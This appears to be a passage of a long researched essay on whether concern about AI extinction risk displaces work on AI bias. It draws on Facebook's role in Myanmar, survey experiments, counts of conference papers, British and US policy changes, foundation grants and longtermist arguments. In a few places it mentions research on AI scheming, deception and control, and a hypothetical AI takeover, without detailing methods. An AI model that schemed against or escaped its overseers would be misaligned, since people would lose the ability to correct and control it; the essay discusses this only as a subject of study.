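score = weight of a like × P(like) + weight of a comment × P(comment) + weight of a share × P(share)

Here P is the predicted probability of each reaction. Engagement is a proxy target. A post that calls the Rohingya invaders may attract many angry comments and shares, and the formula would promote it even though nobody at Facebook wanted to spread hatred.

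### What is known about Facebook's part

The UN mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective". Its chair had gone further in March 2018, saying that social media had played a "determining role". But the mission wrote in its report that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed independent examination. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

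Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. The review, published in November 2018, concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. It also said that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. BSR did not measure how much the ranking system had increased the reach of hateful posts.

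Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest claim about the algorithm, concluding that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that the company, now called Meta, contributed substantially to the atrocities. It relies partly on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released. In one from 2019, employees wrote that there was compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and optimizing for engagement helped hate speech flourish. According to another, from 2020, about 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from Facebook recommending it after other videos.

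These documents are good evidence that the systems could amplify hatred, and the second concerns a man who had campaigned against the Rohingya for years. But both date from after the 2017 attacks. To estimate the effect in 2017, researchers would need to know how many people saw hateful posts in the ranked feed and how many would have seen them in a feed ordered by time. Meta is best placed to make that comparison.

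Even a large increase in exposure would not show how much violence resulted. Myanmar's army drove out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, so it did not need the platform to carry out an expulsion. Facebook could still have made the 2017 violence worse by drawing civilians into it or by building public support for the army. Evidence from Germany makes this plausible. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees more strongly in places with more Facebook users, and that internet and Facebook outages weakened the link. However, civilians carried out most of those attacks, and they may respond to social media differently from soldiers under orders.

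No court has decided whether Meta's ranking system caused any of the harm to the Rohingya. In December 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, arguing that its design choices and poor moderation had contributed to the violence. Meta invoked Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. A federal judge dismissed the suit because the refugees had filed it too late, so the court never examined that question, and the refugees appealed. At the International Court of Justice, The Gambia has accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, but that case concerns the state's responsibility, and Meta is not a party to it.

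## Whether concern about extinction has displaced concern about bias

The distraction argument mentioned earlier, also called the displacement claim, is that concern about extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms. Many critics think this concern has made neglect of minorities worse since 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But a company can neglect a minority without being concerned about extinction. Facebook had two reviewers who could speak Burmese in early 2015, before human extinction from AI was a mainstream political topic.

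### What would count as displacement

A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of AI doomsday helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. Timnit Gebru, who helped run the Gender Shades test, called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns such complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and shifts the attention of companies and lawmakers to future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

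Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the discussion caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for more work on bias. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

A before-and-after comparison therefore proves little. The quantity that matters is

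displacement = support for work on bias without the extinction debate − support with it

Suppose foundations spent $15 million on bias research last year and would have spent $30 million this year, but the extinction debate leads them to spend only $20 million. The debate has displaced $10 million, even though the field's budget has grown. If they cut the budget because a new government disliked the research, that would not be displacement. Nobody can observe what funders would have spent without the debate. Researchers can come close to observing the equivalent for public opinion by showing extinction news to some people and not to others, then comparing how concerned the two groups are about bias.

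### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three such experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

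Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. In essence,

effect = average rating after extinction headlines − average rating with no headlines

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
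| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

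The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false.

Most of the effects on immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found no such drop, but it wasn't an exact repeat. Its participants rated every statement in a category, while those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. A few extinction headlines therefore probably do little to reduce concern about present harms, though they could have a modest effect on how serious those harms seem. The immediate-harms category also combined bias with harms such as misinformation and job losses, so the average might not have moved if people became less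 worried about bias and more worried about jobs.

The experiments don't settle whether concern about extinction has displaced concern about bias, because participants didn't have to choose between the two. A participant can give extinction and bias nine out of ten each, but a foundation with $10 million can't pay for two programs that cost $10 million each. Some commentators think the experiments do settle it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as showing that the displacement claim "simply is not true".

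The experiments also tested survey takers rather than the people who allocate money. A minister may hear about extinction from advisers and executives for years, which could have a different effect from reading five headlines. Even the control group had lived through a year of extinction news before the first experiment, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of slightly more of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding, expertise or what regulators work on. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

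### How much voters and experts worry about extinction

Concern about extinction takes up little of voters' attention. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters polled listed AI among their two most important issues. Voters who expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly made up 25% of the sample, so only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two.

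In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious motive to find the extinction message the weakest. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. But they note that about 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI, though that worry may not lead them to act.

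Concern about job loss may compete with concern about bias more than concern about extinction does. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Nationally, 64% feared job loss and 56% feared cognitive dependency, the next most common fear.

Experts don't rank bias near the top either. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk.

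| Most-chosen risks | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Bias is not among the experts' top five risks. But three of the risks ranked above it concern political power and public information, so fear of extinction can't be the only reason experts chose other risks over bias.

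### What members of minorities worry about

National surveys often include too few members of a minority to measure that group's views precisely. A survey of 1,000 Americans would include about 140 Black adults, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points for them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) warns that its own nationally representative results can't adequately address views by race.

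*Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years.

| | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
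| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Black adults were less negative about AI than white adults but no more positive, partly because more of them were unsure. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether anyone would consider bias a more important concern than extinction.

Questions about particular uses produce a different pattern. In Britain, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 39% of the general population, according to *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The extra concern matches the errors that the National Physical Laboratory measured in Britain's police database, though people may also be thinking of how police have treated them without software.

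In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), most Black adults called racial bias in hiring a major problem. Of those who did, one in five thought AI would make it worse, but more thought AI would reduce it. A person who has faced biased recruiters may reasonably see software as an improvement. But among all American adults, YouGov (2026) found that 32% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% had little or no trust.

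None of these surveys makes people choose between the two risks. To learn what minorities would prioritize, a pollster could ask large samples from each group to divide a fixed budget between reducing bias and preventing catastrophe, and to explain their choices.

### What researchers publish

Papers are a better guide to how researchers spend their time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) counted 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract.

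| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) | 4.1 times |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers also grew faster than the conferences did. The share of papers on neither subject fell from about 95% to 88%, so safety seems to have gained share mostly from general machine learning and reliability research. Papers focused on race stayed at 5–7% of ethics research.

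Ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from safety research. A student who cared about the social effects of AI may have gone into ethics in 2020, while a similar student in 2024 saw more jobs in safety. Researchers could look for this shift by counting how many people who published on ethics before 2023 later moved to safety. An annual count of papers can't reveal such moves, because newcomers may replace the people who leave.

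Most of these safety papers are also not directly about catastrophe. Three subjects make up 72% of them: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Silva and Oduro group control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk as the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, cover these subjects. Some interpretability researchers surely hope to prevent extinction too, so the 28 papers don't include all the work done with that motive. But research on extinction has not necessarily grown as much as safety research overall. Much of the overall growth came as companies released chatbots and researchers looked for ways to attack and restrain them.

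The evidence of neglect within safety research is stronger. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and in six of those, race was just a label in the data. None named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Safety researchers also rarely collected evidence that reveals unequal harm. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers.

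### How definitions change the count

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They counted a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A paper about a racist chatbot would usually count as ethics, so the figure of eight partly reflects how they sorted papers. They acknowledge this and say they chose the definition because it matches the one in companies' safety rules.

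They also checked which words abstracts used for racial harm, whatever the paper's field. Of 254 papers focused on race, 245 used only the vocabulary of ethics, three used that of safety or of both fields, and six used neither. The 245 include papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety tools, but the researchers presented them as ethics problems. This is better evidence of a divide than the figure of eight, although researchers may choose words to suit a conference.

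Using only abstracts lowers the counts in both fields, since a red-teaming paper might report results by race without mentioning race in its abstract. The language model also missed some indirect references, such as "dark-skinned patients". Human review found four errors in its judgments of whether an abstract named Black communities, and all four were omissions. A second model nearly always agreed with the first on that question, but the two agreed only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. The total number of papers in each field is therefore less certain than the finding that almost none of the abstracts mention race.

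Safety papers make up a larger share under a broader definition. Roytburg and Miller, who counted research on robustness and uncertainty as safety, found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both from 2020 to 2025. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over roughly the same period. Of the 1,882 papers that appear in both collections and that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% as safety. Researchers were already studying robustness in 2020, so safety research would probably show a much smaller rise under the broader definition. Both counts cover only conference papers, and AI companies and government institutes publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities themselves, so the 28 papers may leave out much of the work on catastrophic risk.

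### Two sets of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller also examined who writes papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors joined two people in the same community. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of ties were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. For each tie between the communities, those two figures imply 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so

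share of ties within a community = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the share would be about half.

The calculation behind the 83.1% figure uses only two categories of author. But Roytburg and Miller labeled 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both fields. The calculation must either leave out those authors' ties or assign each author to one side. Specialists do mostly keep to their own community, but many researchers have touched on both subjects.

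Separation also doesn't mean that one concern has displaced the other. Communities that share few people compete less for people's time, though they can still compete for grants, conference places and officials' attention. The 83.1% figure is for the whole period from 2020 to 2025, so it doesn't show whether the communities moved apart after concern about extinction became prominent in 2023.

### The British institute that dropped bias

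In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and took bias out of its remit. This is the institutional change that looks most like displacement, because a single body gave up work on bias and kept its work on catastrophic risks.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the decision in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. His department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge program and work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is safe to adopt.

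Kyle also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, 1,500 of them British, were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kyle, because they were rating the risks of AI, and someone can worry about bias without expecting a security institute to handle it.

Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggests that politics played a part. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Many observers thought the declaration's language about inclusion had put off the Trump administration, which opposes diversity programs. Kyle said the institute would avoid both bias and freedom of speech, which fits this reading because both subjects were politically charged in Washington.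 The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't prove that ministers had one.

Meyer also reported that the institute no longer seemed to be working on loss of control. Kyle's letter, written about ten days later, doesn't support this, since it said that risks might come from the models themselves and that the country must not ignore them. Concern about uncontrollable AI therefore outlasted work on bias, which gives the displacement claim some support. But the new remit also kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. It seems to have depended more on whether a risk counted as a security matter than on whether it threatened human survival.

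For a time, concern about catastrophe helped pay for research on bias at the institute. The previous government had founded it partly out of fear that people might lose control of superintelligent AI, but also gave it some work on bias. According to Meyer, the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the new remit suggested that the government no longer considered bias and discrimination a priority.

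### Company rules and the international report

Several leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. They name two exceptions, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian AI company Cohere. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

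Fear of catastrophe clearly shaped these documents, since companies wrote them to address catastrophic risks. Their format also best suits dangers that emerge once a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, a company can promise to add safeguards once a model is able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bias has no such starting point, because weak models discriminate too. Companies still chose to leave bias out, since they could have set a limit on it, such as refusing to release a model whose error rate for any large group is more than twice the average.

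How much the omission of bias harms minorities depends on what companies would have promised otherwise. Without any concern about catastrophe, they might have written frameworks about bias, or no frameworks at all. A framework can cover both, as NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks also influence which tests researchers build and which projects funders support. That influence could plausibly displace work on bias, but their count of papers doesn't test whether it does.

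The International AI Safety Report has also narrowed. The 2025 edition had a section on bias under the heading of malfunctions. In the 2026 edition, that heading covers reliability and loss of control, and bias has no section of its own. Privacy, copyright and environmental harm also lost their sections, while the effects of AI on jobs and on human autonomy each have one. The new selection fits a focus on risks that grow with the abilities of the newest models. A simple shift of attention to extinction would hardly explain why the report kept a section on jobs.

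### Delays in Europe and reversals in the United States

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, welfare and policing. For example, providers must check their data for bias. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

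The European Commission argued for delaying the AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. Extinction wasn't part of the case for delay. The Act's duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing systemic risks, began to apply on schedule in August 2025, well before most of its rules on biased hiring software. Lawmakers had already scheduled the model rules to apply a year before the hiring rules when they passed the Act, and the gap then grew because of industry pressure and missing standards.

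In the United States, the change went beyond AI. Disparate-impact law lets people challenge a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. It suits cases like the health program that used cost to choose patients, where the software had no data on race. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to limit disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allowed. He argued that such liability pushes employers to take race into account and undermines merit. His argument was about civil rights and did not depend on concern about extinction from AI.

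American AI policy provides a rough test of whether concern about extinction has displaced concern about bias. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came a few months after the wave of extinction warnings and covered both dangerous capabilities and discrimination. Trump repealed it in January 2025. The next month, as Meyer reports, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". The federal government thus took up both concerns in 2023 and retreated from both in 2025. If they competed for a fixed amount of political attention, one should have gained when the other lost. That they rose and fell together suggests that the politics of regulation affected both.

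### Where the money went

Some foundations gave more to groups working on bias after extinction became prominent. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford also increased its support for DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

| Ford Foundation grant | Awarded in 2021, per year | Awarded in August 2023, per year |
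|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts concerned mainly with AI's present harms. These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the extinction debate made funding for such work disappear. They don't rule out that funding grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided to give some of the August money before the warnings. The grants also came before the political changes of 2025.

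Government spending in Britain was much less even. In 2023, the government gave the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million. The same year, it offered up to £400,000, or 1/250 of that sum, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which Kyle later cited as one of the places where work on bias would continue. The comparison is imperfect, because the institute worked on some social harms at first and other public bodies also deal with discrimination. It also doesn't show that the £100 million would have gone to bias research if ministers had not feared catastrophe, since they might have spent it on hospitals or on making AI more powerful.

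## Ranking present harm against extinction risk

The government might have been right to spend £100 million on Britain's AI taskforce even if the money had come out of a budget for bias research. Judging that requires comparing a small chance that AI kills everyone with harm that particular groups already suffer.

### Probability times scale

The argument for putting extinction first begins with a multiplication:

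expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive

The forecasters' estimate of a roughly 3% extinction risk this century implies 240 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, far more than anyone attributes to biased AI.

The number grows enormously if future generations count. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could have descendants for another billion years. If a billion people lived at any one time over that period, for about a century each, there would be 10^16 lives (ten thousand trillion). Cutting the risk of extinction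 by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he estimated about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

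### How much depends on future people

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They compare AI safety work with bed nets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that chance by 1% in relative terms. The last row of the table uses their most cautious estimate of the future population, 100 trillion people. The two middle rows apply the same method to the 8 billion people alive now.

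| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 |
| AI safety, 0.1% risk, present people only | 0.008 |
| AI safety, 3% risk, present people only | 0.24 |
| AI safety, 0.1% risk, future people included | 100 |

At a risk of 0.1%, AI safety work saves more lives than bed nets only if future people count, but at 3% it saves more even if only present people do. The least certain number is the effect of the $1 billion, for which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is no hard evidence. If the money prevented only 0.01% of catastrophes, bed nets would save ten times as many present lives, even at a risk of 3%. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a rough calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that work on preventing extinction is about as cost-effective as work on global health or animal welfare if only current lives count.

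Some philosophers think it isn't bad if happy people never come to exist, because nobody is then worse off. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover, or a dictatorship that AI keeps in power, might leave a huge population with bad lives, so preventing it would help people who are going to exist anyway. They concede that their argument fails if well-being counts for even modestly less merely because it comes later. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone must give up other plausible principles, and that critics would do better to dispute its factual claims.

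*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes how Alexandrie and Eden question whether preventing extinction is special in its effect on future lives. They grant for the sake of argument that most lives lie in the far future, but bed nets also affect how many people live. If a child saved from malaria has descendants for thousands of years, a fair comparison has to count them too.

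Factors other than survival could also shape the far future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural diversity. The expected value of the future would be 99% of what it could be without this government and 95% with it, so maximizing the chance of survival would mean choosing the worse option. The loss would be permanent for a minority whose culture such a government suppressed.

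### Harm that people can already see

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the statement on extinction signed by scientists and executives. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Existing systems, they argued, were already causing concentrated harm that people could reduce now. They also asked why anyone would trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling present AI.

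AI systems have become far more capable since May 2023, so the claim that dangerous ones are a long way off needs a new defense. But the argument about urgency doesn't depend entirely on that claim. If a city delays fixing its face recognition system for a year, it cannot undo that year's wrongful arrests. A year's delay in extinction research might do no harm or might be fatal, depending on how long the research takes and how soon dangerous systems arrive.

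Lazar and colleagues also distrust the executives who signed the statement. They think the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and power, and that these executives were best placed to do so. Crary (2023) argues more broadly that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and doesn't examine the economic arrangements behind that misery. Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades argues in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that a system doesn't need superintelligence to cause someone's death.

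Certainty is a weaker reason for putting present harm first than it seems, because an expected-value calculation already includes it. The calculation counts a certain harm in full and a harm with a 1% chance at a hundredth of its size. But certainty also makes results easier to check. A city can count wrongful arrests before and after it changes its software, while nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from 3% to 2.9999%.

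Bostrom replies that a risk can be serious even if nobody can measure it. If a cave might hold a hungry lion, it would be foolish to walk in on the grounds that the probability is unknown. Doubt about an estimate can even raise the probability we should assign to a disaster. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

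But the same doubt applies to the remedies. Greaves and MacAskill consider medieval people who wanted to benefit the far future and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They respond that people can still choose rationally among the options they know about, even if they have probably overlooked something important. On the separate worry that the distant effects of any action are unpredictable, they say it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems reasonable, but knowing that the research is more likely to help than to backfire does not give us a reliable figure for lives saved per $100.

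Philosophers also disagree about whether to maximize expected value at all. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such rules do not favor longtermist programs and sometimes favor hastening extinction, since a long future could contain terrible suffering. Many readers will take this as proof that the moral theory behind the calculation is flawed. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, think caution about risk strengthens their case for longtermism.

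Some people who put extinction first claim more than the arithmetic supports. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". But a man whom police wrongly jail for months in 2026 loses that time whatever happens in 2060. And if there is a 3% chance that AI causes extinction this century, there is a 97% chance that it doesn't and that people live with whatever discrimination they failed to fix.

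### The eugenics charge

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, has its roots in eugenics. They group seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The best known are transhumanism (using technology to enhance humans), effective altruism and longtermism.

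Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their argument as follows. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies are closely connected to it. Discriminatory attitudes survive among their followers, for example in a preoccupation with IQ. Some followers are billionaires whose money has driven the attempt to build AGI. Because AGI has no defined use, nobody can design adequate tests for it, and the resulting unsafe systems hurt marginalized groups most. Companies then talk about extinction to present themselves as guardians of humanity. DAIR, Gebru's institute, describes this on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

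Silva and Oduro extend this charge by drawing on Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats white, bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. In their view, the scope of AI safety determines whose well-being is taken to represent everyone's, and therefore whose suffering counts as a catastrophe rather than as bias.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. The acronym also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argue in an essay that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics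 ignore. They also discussed the subject on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

Brennan also denies that these communities would sacrifice living people for tiny chances of a distant paradise. Their philosophers mostly treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and people who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and near. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in 1,000. Someone who accepts his figures will worry more about AI, while someone who thinks AI is harmless will worry more about the climate.

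The groups do overlap, and several of the labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation, which researchers now use to measure discrimination. To refute the case for putting extinction first, a critic has to challenge its probabilities or its values.

The history is more relevant to the values. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity survives but never reaches an advanced level of technology, so a world that ended poverty and racism and then stopped inventing things would qualify. He also suggests that permanently preventing people from transforming human biology might be a catastrophe. Critics can fairly ask who chose that technological ideal for everyone else, but they can reject it and still think that the death of 8 billion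 people, including every member of every minority, would be the worst thing that could happen.

The complaint about accountability also doesn't depend on any link between the idea of extinction risk and eugenics, because a company could talk about extinction risk to avoid questions about a biased product either way. The evidence on displacement is relevant to whether this happens.

### Risks that some people bear for others

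Expected-value calculations add up harms without regard to who suffers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares a 90% chance of killing one person with a 1% chance of killing each of 100 people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so someone who minimizes expected deaths must choose the 90% risk to one person. Many people would consider that unfair.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefits to the whole country may outweigh the total damage to health, but the neighbors bear all of the damage and get only a small share of the benefits. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car through a town. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Except in unusual cases,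 Hansson would let others override the right only when it is in the interest of the person at risk.

Police face recognition resembles the factory in that everyone may benefit if police catch more criminals, but the danger of a false match falls on people whose photographs are in the database, and more heavily on some ethnic groups than others. By Hansson's standard, Detroit's police would have to justify Porcha Woodruff's arrest by showing that the whole arrangement, including any compensation for mistakes, leaves people in her position better off, and pointing to crimes solved across the city would not be enough.

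This objection is strongest against whoever creates the risk. A company that sells biased software exposes people to harm, and it could not make up for this by donating to extinction research. A foundation that funds extinction research instead of bias research fails to help some people, but it does not expose them to harm.

However, Hansson's principle does not rank present harm above extinction risk. If advanced AI might kill everyone, its developers are imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, many of whom may gain little from the technology. The same right protects these people. The principle therefore gives a reason to restrain both developers who cause present harm and those who risk extinction, but no way to choose between two programs that each protect someone.

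### Extra weight for people who are worse off

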